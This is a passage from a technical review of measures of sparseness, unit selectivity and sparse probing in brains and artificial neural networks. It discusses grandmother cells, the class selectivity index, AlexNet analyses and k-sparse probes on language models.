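The entropy row differs from Hurley and Rickard, who conclude that Shannon entropy fails every criterion. Their formula divides each squared activation by the sum of the squares, so scaling the activations can't affect it. Entropy also rises as activity spreads over more units, so it measures density, and reversing its sign changes most of the results. They also list the ratio $\sqrt{\sum r_i^2}/\sum r_i$ as failing Rising Tide, but in their own test case it falls from 0.657 for (1, 3, 5) to 0.637 for (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), as the criterion requires.

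A measure can meet all six criteria and still be the wrong one for distributedness, as the Cloning criterion shows most clearly. Among the codes for 16 coloured shapes, the ten-copies code used ten units per object and the local code used one. Any measure that meets Cloning must give both codes the same score, and $a$ is 1/16 for both. That is reasonable for someone interested in the share of the layer in use, but it doesn't reflect the redundancy that lets the ten-copies code survive damage. L0 does reflect it, since it is 10 for the ten-copies code and 1 for the local code.

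Trained networks sometimes contain units that are never active, and these lower $a$ without changing the working part of the code. For example, adding eight inactive units to a layer of eight equally active ones lowers $a$ from 1 to 0.5.

### Many units on one input, or one unit on many inputs

All these formulas also apply to one unit's activations on many inputs. *Population sparseness* describes the activity of many units on one input, and *lifetime sparseness* describes the activity of one unit over many inputs. In the terms used earlier, population sparseness concerns an item's spread and lifetime sparseness concerns a unit's sharing.

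Simple counts always agree on average, because the mean spread of the items fixes the mean sharing of the units. Measures that depend on the size of the activations can disagree completely. Consider three codes for eight inputs in eight units:

| Code | Population $a$ | Lifetime $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot: each input has its own unit | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Loud input: every unit is at 10 on one input and at 1 on the others | 1 | 0.338 |
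| Loud unit: one unit is always at 10 and the others are always at 1 | 0.338 | 1 |

In the loud-input code, all eight units have the same activation as one another on every input, so the population is as dense as possible, yet each unit responds mainly to one input. In the loud-unit code, one unit dominates the layer on every input, so the population looks fairly sparse. But no unit's activation changes from one input to the next, so the code carries no information about the input.

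Berkes and colleagues write that the two averages are equal if the units are statistically independent. But the averages differ in the loud-unit code, whose units are trivially independent because they never change. The units also need similar ranges of activation, so Berkes and colleagues rescale each neuron's firing rate before calculating population sparseness. Rescaling the loud-unit code makes all its activations equal, and both kinds of $a$ become 1. Rescaling doesn't help with the loud-input code, whose units rise and fall together.

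High population sparseness is weak evidence of a local code. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* describes a score of $S = 1$ as a local code in which a single neuron is active for each stimulus, but the score would also be 1 if the same neuron were active for every stimulus. A one-hot code also needs high lifetime sparseness, which means that each neuron responds to few stimuli.

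In the face-recognition network, competition leaves one active unit per group, which makes the population sparse. To prevent the same unit from winning every time, each unit has a threshold that adjusts until its average activity reaches $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of units in the group. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tested which of seven mechanisms helped small networks go from memorising their training data to generalising. Homeostasis gave the strongest and most consistent benefit on both test problems.

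### Values measured in cortex

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the neuronal representation of stimuli*, recorded neurons in the temporal visual cortex of macaques looking at 23 faces and 45 other images. The neurons responded mainly to faces. Their lifetime $a$ averaged 0.65, which suggests a rather distributed code. Subtracting each neuron's spontaneous firing rate lowered the average to 0.33 over all the images and 0.60 over the faces alone.

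The baseline has such a large effect because of Rising Tide. Adding 1 to every activation in (5, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) raises $a$ from 0.286 to 0.615, even though the differences between activations stay the same. The value of $a$ computed from total firing rates is relevant to the energy that a code consumes, while the value computed from changes from baseline may better reflect what a neuron adds when a stimulus appears. The gap between 0.33 and 0.60 shows that neurons can be selective for faces in general and still respond to many different faces.

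In a later review, *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, Rolls and Treves (2011) call the cortical code "sparse distributed" and report firing rates that roughly follow an exponential or gamma distribution. In an exponential distribution, rates become steadily rarer as they increase, and $a$ is 0.5.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported a much lower figure in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques while imaging neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), 1,225 in one animal and 982 in the other. On average, only 0.49% of the neurons in one monkey and 0.42% in the other responded to an image at more than half their peak level.

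The contrast with the 1995 figures depends partly on the measures. Suppose a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, so that its $a$ is 0.5. Its strongest response to 2,250 images would be about 8.3 times its mean response, and it would exceed half of that peak for only about 1.6% of the images. The neuron would therefore be moderately distributed as measured by $a$, but extremely sparse by the half-peak measure. The half-peak measure also depends on the number of images, because a neuron shown more images is likely to reach a higher peak. With 68 images, this neuron would exceed half its peak for about 9% of them.

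Tang and colleagues also found that each neuron responded strongly to an average of 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other, and concluded that population and lifetime sparseness go together. But they used the same threshold for both calculations, so the two averages had to agree, apart from rounding.

*Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* mistakes these percentages for lifetime sparseness values of 0.49 and 0.41, and describes them as somewhat lower than its own values. But a neuron that is fully on for 0.49% of images and off for the rest has an $S$ of more than 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages indicate an extremely sparse code.

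In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used skewness, which measures how far a distribution stretches towards high values. Skewness doesn't depend on the baseline, because adding a constant to every response leaves it unchanged. They trained deep networks to imitate individual neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4, then used them to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million images. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated with that of the recorded responses (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4).

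In both areas, the neurons formed a continuum from very sparse to not sparse at all. Karantzas and colleagues classed neurons with a skewness below 2 as non-sparse, a cutoff they chose for convenience. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, as does a neuron that is on for about 15% of images and off for the rest. In many non-sparse neurons, one visual feature raised activity above a high baseline rate and another lowered it below that rate. Counting active neurons leaves out the information carried by responses below the baseline.

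Whether the brain optimises its codes for sparseness is a separate question. If it does, the codes should become sparser as it learns. Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood, and found that sparseness decreased with age by all three of their measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. In rats, sparseness increased under anaesthesia, although anaesthesia should disrupt any active process that keeps a code sparse. However, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that sparseness can fall while a model learns a sparse code, which weakens the argument from the ferrets.

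Absolute values are also hard to interpret. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that there is no obvious standard for how sparse cortex is, and that responses become sparser when an image covers more of the visual field.

### Values measured in artificial networks

Counting active units is easy in a network that uses ReLU, because inactive units output exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the share of zeros in the MLP layers of two language models that use squared ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter model, about 50% of activations were zero at the start of training, as expected if random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. The share then rose quickly to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text.

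About 7% of the neurons in Nemotron-H-8B's MLP layers are active on a typical token. This average doesn't show whether each neuron is active on 7% of tokens or the same 7% of neurons are active on every token. The average is stable from batch to batch, but it would be stable in either case.

Most current language models use smoother functions that almost never give exactly zero, so L0 would count nearly every neuron as active. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps only the largest activations in a vector, just enough to reach a fraction $p$ of its L1 norm, and sets the rest to zero. For (5, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), $p = 0.6$ keeps only the first unit, while $p = 0.9$ keeps all four active units.

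Szatkowski and colleagues choose $p$ by testing how much the model's performance drops. They define *critical sparsity* as the largest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, and it was generally higher for the activations of MLP neurons than for other vectors in the MLP block. It also varied considerably between tasks. The number of neurons a model needs therefore depends on the task and on how much error is acceptable.

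Critical sparsity and the share of zeros in a ReLU network are different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A ReLU neuron can be active but unnecessary. *BitSparse* counts such a neuron as active, while Szatkowski and colleagues might remove it.

Entropy can also have two meanings. It can measure how much a neuron's activation varies or how evenly its activity is spread over the inputs. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) uses the first meaning. It sorts each neuron's activations over many inputs into bins and calculates the entropy of how often each bin occurs. A neuron with the same activation on eight inputs has an entropy of 0 by this method, because all its activations fall into one bin, but its normalised entropy over the eight inputs, which measures evenness, is 1. A neuron that is active on just one of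 the eight has 0.54 bits of entropy by the paper's method and a normalised entropy of 0. The two measures therefore rank these neurons in opposite orders.

Bansal and colleagues used their measure to study memorisation. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, and coloured some of the training images in a way that gave away the right answer. As more images had this cue, the networks relied on it more and the entropy of their neurons fell. Networks that memorised individual examples with wrong labels had high entropy. Networks with the same architecture can therefore have different distributedness scores because they have learned different solutions to their task.

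Samengo and Treves offer a way to estimate sparseness without counting active units. If on-off neurons are independent and each is active for a small share $q$ of $p$ stimuli, then each of the first few neurons adds about $q\,(1+\ln p)/\ln 2$ bits of information about which stimulus is present. For 32 stimuli, this is about $6.4\,q$ bits, so a gain of 0.1 bits per neuron implies that each neuron is active for roughly 1.6% of the stimuli. Real neurons have graded, noisy responses, so the estimate gives the sparseness of an equivalent on-off code rather than of the neurons themselves.

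### Active units that do not matter

A unit can be active without affecting the network's output. Its outgoing weights may be close to zero, or another unit may cancel its effect. Activity-based measures can't detect either case because they use only the activations.

Sparseness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying one ReLU neuron's activation by 21 and dividing its outgoing weights by 21 leaves the output unchanged, but it can turn the activation vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) into (21, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which lowers population $a$ from 1 to 0.219. L0 doesn't change, and neither does any neuron's lifetime $a$, because it is computed from that neuron's activations alone and the scale factor cancels. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the norm of its outgoing weight vector removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron's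 output.

Small activations can also matter. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey was seeing. Using all responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. The strongest 0.5% of responses were enough to reach about half of this accuracy, but reaching 99% of the full accuracy took the strongest 40% in one monkey and 30% in the other. Counting only strongly active neurons misses the information in the weaker responses, although the decoder's success doesn't prove that the brain uses that information.

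Silent units can also carry information. Samengo and Treves point out that a local code needs only 31 noiseless units to identify 32 stimuli, because if all 31 are silent, the stimulus must be the one without a unit. L0 for that stimulus is zero, yet the network can identify it as reliably as any other. To find out which units the output depends on, researchers need causal measures, which involve changing activations and observing the effect.

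## Measuring how selective single units are

A researcher can measure how selective a unit is by showing the network many inputs and checking whether the unit responds to one thing or to several. Counts of active units don't show this. A unit that responds to only one thing looks like the dedicated unit of a local code. Before anyone could test every unit in a large artificial network, psychologists and neuroscientists were already arguing about whether such a unit really is dedicated to that thing.

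### Grandmother cells

The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" in 1969 for an imaginary neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, states the general hypothesis that a person identifies a familiar word, object or face when a single neuron fires beyond some threshold. He thinks critics often attack a straw man. He equates grandmother cells with the units of a localist model, which by Page's definition may also respond weakly to similar things.

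Page published a "localist manifesto" for psychology in 2000, and in 2009 Bowers argued that recordings from brains fit local codes. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the best-known recordings in 2005, from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Panel Session*, an email discussion among cognitive scientists, quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch on one neuron in the hippocampus that "responded only to photos of" the actress Jennifer Aniston. An earlier study of 850 temporal-lobe neurons had found one that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to one other.

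Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that no such recording can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing, because nobody can test it on every possible stimulus. The neuron might also respond to faces outside the set, or it might be responding to some detail that only one of the 27 faces had.

Testing neurons on only a few stimuli can make them look much more selective than they are. Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 things and each neuron responds to a random 100 of them, or 0.5%. A researcher shows the person 100 of these things. A neuron responds to at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or 39%, and to exactly one with probability $100 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{99}$, or 30%. About three quarters of the neurons that respond at all would therefore appear to be dedicated to a single thing, although each responds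 to 100.

These numbers are close to Quian Quiroga and colleagues' own 2008 estimate. They calculated that a familiar thing activates about two in 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. That is about 2 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons, and each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 things. Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 might all be images of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate came from the share of distinct stimuli that activate a neuron, which was at least 0.2%. If a neuron responded to only one stimulus, there could be no more than 500 stimuli in total, far fewer than a person can recognise.

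### Responding to something and coding for it

Bowers had anticipated part of this reply. He thought the critical question was whether a neuron *codes for* more than one thing, and that a neuron could respond to several things while coding for only one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he never defined "codes for", and they proposed a meaning based on a 1981 model of reading in which every word has a unit. The input *blur* strongly activates the unit for *blur* and partly activates the unit for *blue*, so the unit for *blue* responds to both words. But all the model's information about *blue* as a word is in that unit's connections, so removing the unit would remove the word.

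Under this reading, Bowers's claim is about where a network stores its knowledge, but recordings measure only activity. A neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston and to nothing else in the test could be a local representation of her, or one of 2 million neurons that together form a sparse distributed representation. We can't tell which from its responses alone, so selectivity is at best indirect evidence of a local code.

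Plaut and McClelland also asked what counts as one thing. A grandmother is a clear case, but people can recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so a localist theory needs units for classes such as *toast*. There are many kinds of toast, and however many of these have their own units, some distinction that matters in some situation will be missing. If each piece of toast a person has seen has its own unit instead, recognising a new piece depends on many of those units together, which Plaut and McClelland do not consider a local code.

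The evidence from brain damage counts mainly against the idea of a single, irreplaceable grandmother cell. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) argues that if single neurons were responsible for recognition, some patients should have lost the ability to recognise just one face or object, and it found no reports of such patients. But most localist theories assume several copies of each unit, and an injury in one place need not destroy them all.

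### An index, a precision score and a strict test

Some units in artificial networks have also become famous. In 2012 a team at Google trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded strongly to cats' faces. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found a unit whose activation indicated whether the review was favourable. In 2021 another OpenAI team studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found "multimodal" neurons that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words, including one that responded to Spider-Man.

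Researchers have several ways to put a number on the selectivity of such units. The *class selectivity index*, which Ari Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience in 2018, compares a unit's mean activation for its best class, $\mu_A$, with its mean activation for everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

If activations can't be negative, the index runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean activation, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. At a score of 0.5, the highest class mean is three times the mean for the other classes, and at 0.9 it is 19 times.

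*Precision* is calculated from only the inputs that activate the unit most. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured it by taking the 60 images that activated a unit most and asking people what the images had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit's precision for lamps was 0.83. They called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.

The strictest measure is a test that Bowers and his co-workers applied to small networks in 2014. A unit passes for a class if every member of the class activates it more than every non-member does. The score is the gap between the weakest member and the strongest non-member:

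$$\text{gap} = \min_{x \in A} a(x) - \max_{x \notin A} a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$. If the weakest member reaches 0.8 and the strongest non-member 0.25, the gap is 0.55. Bowers and his co-workers called a unit localist if the gap exceeded 0.5. They also scored units that switch *off* for one class, with a negative sign. A neuron can have one main job, as Cammarata estimates most neurons in one language model do, without passing this test.

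Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, added a graded version of the strict test called *recall at perfect precision*. This measure is the share of the class's members that activate the unit more than any non-member does, so it equals 1 only if the unit passes the strict test.

The table shows all four measures for imaginary units in a network that sorts images into ten classes of 1,000 images each, one of which is cats. The first three units are modelled on examples by Gale and colleagues.

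| Unit's activation | Selectivity index | Precision (top 60) | Recall at perfect precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a single cat image, 0 for all other images | 1 | about 0.11 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 for every cat, 0 for all other images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 for every cat, 0.8 for all other images | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 for 60 of the cats, 0.5 for all other images | 0.03 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |

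The first unit doesn't respond to 999 of the 1,000 cats, but its index is 1 because its mean activation is 0.001 for cats and 0 for everything else, and $(0.001 - 0)/(0.001 + 0) = 1$. Its precision assumes that the other 59 places are filled at random from the images that don't activate it. The third unit separates cats from everything else perfectly, but its index is only 0.06 because of its high baseline. Subtracting 0.8 from all its activations would raise the index to 1. The fourth unit has perfect precision even though its activations don't distinguish most cats from other images.

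The index becomes less informative as the number of classes grows. A unit that responds equally to ten classes out of 1,000, and to no others, has an index of 0.98 for each of the ten, because the other nine barely raise the mean response to the remaining 999 classes. A polysemantic unit can therefore score as almost perfectly selective. Gale and colleagues found a milder case in a real network, where one unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. The images that activated it most strongly were more often of orangutans than of either, but its precision for orangutans was only 0.14.

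The index can also be low for a unit that carries a lot of information. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) trained a network with six hidden units on an enlarged version of Hinton's family-tree task, with six families and 312 facts. Each hidden unit responded most to a medium-sized input and less to larger or smaller ones. One unit had six distinct activation levels, one for each family, so its activation identified the family perfectly. If those levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the unit's index would be only 0.43.

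Four of the other hidden units had levels that corresponded to particular groups of relatives. No single level identified Victoria's father, for example, but the levels of the four units together did. The code for individual people was therefore distributed, even though the units were easy to interpret. Bowers reports that earlier work found these interpretable levels, and some local codes, in networks with such units but not in networks with the more usual S-shaped activation function. The choice of activation function can therefore affect how local a code looks.

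### The same image network under each measure

Gale and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly and looked at 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. Many units were selective by the index. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any layer passed the strict test.

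Different units also scored highest on each measure. The table shows the unit with the highest index and the unit with the highest precision in each layer, with precision calculated over the top 100 images.

| Layer | How the unit was chosen | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 5 | Highest index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| | Highest precision | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Fully connected layer 6 | Highest index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
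| | Highest precision | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected layer 7 | Highest index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| | Highest precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In layer 6, the unit with the highest index had a precision of 0.01, so only one of its top 100 images came from its supposed class. Across all units, the correlation between the index and precision was 0.38. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues concluded that selective units are important for recognising objects, while Morcos and colleagues found that they weren't especially important. Zhou and colleagues chose units by precision and Morcos and colleagues by the index, so they were partly describing different units.

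The high-precision unit in layer 6 seemed to detect Monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of its top 60 images. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the photographs, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. The best recall at perfect precision in the whole network was 0.08, for a different Monarch unit.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each unit best separated a class from the rest. They scored the separation by *informedness*, the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. Although the Monarch unit in layer 6 scored 0.82, they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs.

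That last figure is a harsh measure because Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the photographs. Even an excellent detector that responded to 99% of Monarchs and only 1% of other images would respond to about 1,200 Monarchs and 7,200 other images, so 85% of its responses would be false alarms. The low recall at perfect precision is better evidence that the unit isn't a Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

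Gale and colleagues also checked units that the Network Dissection method had labelled as bus detectors in two other image networks. All 49 had a precision below 0.6, and some scored 0. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier labels, because Network Dissection works region by region, whereas Gale and colleagues used one label per photograph. A street scene with a bus in the background may have a different label, in which case responding to the bus would lower the unit's precision.

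Another common way to interpret a unit is to generate artificial images that activate it as strongly as possible. Bowers argued in 2017 that a recognisable image is consistent with a local code. Gale and colleagues, who included Bowers, asked volunteers whether such images showed a familiar object. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for less than 5% of the hidden units in the two layers tested. For the few hidden units with recognisable images, the object that people named rarely matched the class with the unit's highest selectivity index. A recognisable image is therefore weak evidence that a unit is selective for a class.

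### Networks that remember lists of words

Bowers and his co-workers had already found units in much smaller networks that passed the strict test. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) tested whether networks learn local codes to avoid the ambiguity that arises when several distributed patterns are active in the same units at once. If so, a network that must hold several words at once should learn more selective units than one that handles a single word at a time.

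*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) describes the network that Bowers and his co-workers used. It was recurrent, meaning that its 200 hidden units also received their own previous activations and could use them as a short-term memory. The network received a list of three-letter words from an artificial 30-letter alphabet, one word at a time, and after the last word it had to turn on the output units for all the words in the list together. Bowers and his co-workers trained separate networks on lists of one, three, five or seven words, and then recorded each hidden unit's activation for single words.

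With a vocabulary of 30 words, many hidden units passed the strict test for a particular word. They were more common when the lists were longer and when the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest version, the networks had dedicated units for an average of 21 of the 30 words. With 300 words there were too few hidden units to give each word its own, and the networks learned units for individual letters instead:

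| Words per list | Letter units, average of five networks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 95% |
| 5 | 28 | 80% |
| 7 | 28 | 20% |

The increase from 0 to 28 is what the theory predicts. But the networks trained on seven-word lists had as many letter units as those trained on five-word lists and still got most lists wrong, so having selective units did not guarantee good performance.

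A second set of simulations linked selective units to generalisation, which the PDP group had presented as an advantage of distributed codes. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained networks to recall words in order and then tested them on words they had never seen. Networks trained on lists from a 30-word vocabulary failed badly on the new words and had no selective letter units. Those trained on lists from a 300-word vocabulary did very well and had an average of 12 letter units with a gap above 0.5. One such unit was highly active for words containing *k* and almost silent for all others.

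Bowers and colleagues explain the difference by how the networks can resolve ambiguous patterns. With only 30 words, a network can pick the familiar words most likely to have produced the pattern, but this fails when the words are new. With 300 words there are too many possible combinations for this to work, so the network learns letter units, which also work for new words. Networks trained on one word at a time had no selective units with either vocabulary, yet after extended training they got 81% of new words right with the small vocabulary and 100% with the large one. Distributed codes therefore generalised well as long as the network handled one word at a time.

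Removing a letter unit sometimes made the network fail on words with that letter, so some of these units were more than by-products. However, the main finding of 2014 may not be robust. Martin, who worked with Bowers at Bristol, failed to replicate it in a new series of simulations, in which a greater risk of ambiguous patterns did not lead to more highly selective units. Gale and colleagues note that AlexNet's lack of localist units fits the theory, because AlexNet handles one image at a time, but that the difference could instead come from the much smaller size of the recurrent networks.

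### Selectivity and the structure of the task

Martin found that selectivity depended more on how systematic the task was, meaning how consistently similar inputs belonged to the same class. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and made the task less systematic by shuffling the labels of some of the digits. The average unit had an informedness of 0.50 for its best class with correct labels, and 0.29 when the labels of eight of the ten digits were shuffled. The networks with shuffled labels also learned less well, averaging only 60% accuracy on their training images, which might account for part of the fall.

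A change in the opposite direction avoids that problem. Martin added a few bright pixels to the images of some digits, and the position of the pixels gave away the correct answer. All these networks reached 100% accuracy, and average informedness rose from 0.52 without the extra pixels to 0.60 when five digits had them. It fell to 0.55 when all ten digits had them, and Martin could not explain why.

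The experiment with shuffled labels also shows that sparseness and class selectivity can change in opposite directions. Plaut and McClelland had predicted that less systematic tasks would lead to sparser activity, and they did. The share of images for which the average unit was active fell from 62% with correct labels to 47% with eight digits shuffled. A researcher who measured only sparseness would conclude that the code had become more local, but measuring class selectivity would lead to the opposite conclusion. This can happen because a unit can respond to fewer images while those images come from a wider mixture of classes.

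In another experiment, Martin found a network that performed well on a class even though every hidden unit was more selective for some other class. The network recognised the class from a combination of units, so labelling each unit with the class it was most selective for would have wrongly suggested that the network did not represent that class.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

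All these results describe the selectivity that networks happen to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed it directly, to test whether image networks need selective units at all. They averaged the class selectivity index over all the hidden units and added it to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}.$$

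A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. They trained 20 networks from different random weights at each setting.

In a ResNet18 network trained on small photographs, the average index without the penalty was 0.35, meaning that a typical unit's mean activation was about twice as high for its best class as for the others. With $\alpha = -1$, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy on new images rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy suffered only when the index fell below about 0.10. In a smaller network trained on simpler images, Leavitt and Morcos reduced the index by a factor of 20 and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy.

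Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy, even at the smallest positive $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos showed that most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs at a setting where accuracy had already fallen. This ruled out the explanation that units had become like the one that responds to a single cat image, which has a perfect selectivity index but is almost useless.

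The penalty could also have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, just as a rotation can turn a local code into a distributed one. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the combinations of units with the highest possible class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the layers closest to the output. Leavitt and Morcos then compared networks with and without the penalty using a measure that ignores rotations and changes of baseline, and the networks still differed. The penalty had therefore changed the representation itself, though raised baselines may still account for some of the fall in the index.

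The experiment is strong evidence that image networks don't need hidden units selective for the classes they are trained to recognise, but weaker evidence about other kinds of selectivity. A unit that responds only to wheels would be active for cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity would be low even though it represents one thing.

Later experiments found that class selectivity has some uses. In a follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos reported that networks with less of it coped better with blurred or noisy images but were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive and colleagues, 2023) found that class-selective units in a larger image network appeared in the first few passes through the training data and then became much less common. Penalising selectivity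 during this early period impaired the finished network, whereas penalising it later had little effect on accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective units in a trained network are largely left over from early training.

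## Measuring how many units are needed to read a concept out

Selectivity measures score units one at a time, so they can miss a concept that a network represents only by a combination of units. Probes can detect such combinations. The number of units a probe needs before its score stops improving is a measure of distributedness, although it also depends on the classifier, the test inputs and how much the units duplicate one another.

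### The k-sparse probe

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ units. If $S$ is the chosen set of units, the probe's answer is "present" whenever

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,a_i > 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the classifier to examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label a set of inputs by whether they contain the concept, and record the layer's activations on each.
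2. Choose $k$ units.
3. Fit the classifier to those units on some of the inputs, and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat with a larger $k$, and see where the score levels off.

Choosing the units is the difficult part because there are too many possible sets to test. Each MLP layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which make about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ different sets of ten. A common shortcut is to rank units by how much their mean activation differs between inputs with and without the concept, but this can miss useful units. Suppose unit A's activation is the sum of the concept and an unrelated property, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, while unit B's activation is the unrelated property alone. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, A alone gives 75% accuracy and B alone gives 50%, the same as guessing. Subtracting B from A gives the concept exactly, but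 the ranking puts B last because its mean activation is the same with and without the concept.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used two better methods. For large $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated until $k$ neurons remained. For small $k$, they used an algorithm that finds the best set and proves it is the best. However, they first discarded neurons with small differences in mean activation, so the proof doesn't cover neurons like B.

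### Two codes with the same scores

Suppose half the inputs contain a concept. A probe on the best single unit is right 70% of the time, and a probe on the best ten units is right 95% of the time. At least two quite different codes could produce these scores.

In one code, every unit provides weak evidence of the concept. Each unit's activation follows a bell curve whose mean is 1.05 standard deviations higher when the concept is present, and each unit's random variation is independent of the others'. A probe on $k$ units has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.524\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The accuracy is 70% for one unit and 95% for ten.

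In the other code, the concept is *athlete* and each of the ten units detects one sport perfectly. Footballers make up 40% of the athletes, players of the nine other detected sports make up 50%, and the remaining 10% play sports that have no unit. Half of the inputs are athletes. A probe on the football unit classifies every non-athlete and 40% of the athletes correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. A probe on all ten units classifies 90% of the athletes correctly, which raises the accuracy to 95%.

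The scores show that ten units are enough for 95% accuracy and, if the search was thorough, that no single unit gives a linear classifier more than 70%. They don't show whether each of the ten units is meaningful on its own. Raising $k$ to 20 may help, because accuracy would rise to 99% with weak units but stay at 95% with the sports code. Checking which units are active together also helps, since each athlete activates only one sport unit. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that this check fails for a concept such as *living female soccer player*, which a network could represent with one neuron for each of its three properties. All three neurons would be active together, as they might be in a code whose units aren't individually meaningful.

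### Early counts in language models

Researchers had used probes to rank the units of language networks several years earlier. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier on all the units of a translation network's encoder and ranked the units by the size of their weights. The classifier identified the part of speech of English words with 93.5% accuracy. It reached 89.1% when retrained on only the top 10% of units and 80.6% when retrained on only the bottom 10%. The information was therefore unevenly spread, but even the lowest-ranked units held much of it.

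Much of this accuracy may come from identifying the word the network had received. Giving each word its most common part of speech was 91.6% accurate, so any units that help identify the word also help the probe.

Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-weighted units were needed to make up a quarter of the total weight for each category. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, the end of a sentence needed fewer than ten, and months of the year needed a couple. Of the ten words that most activated one unit, nine were names of months and the other was *presidential*.

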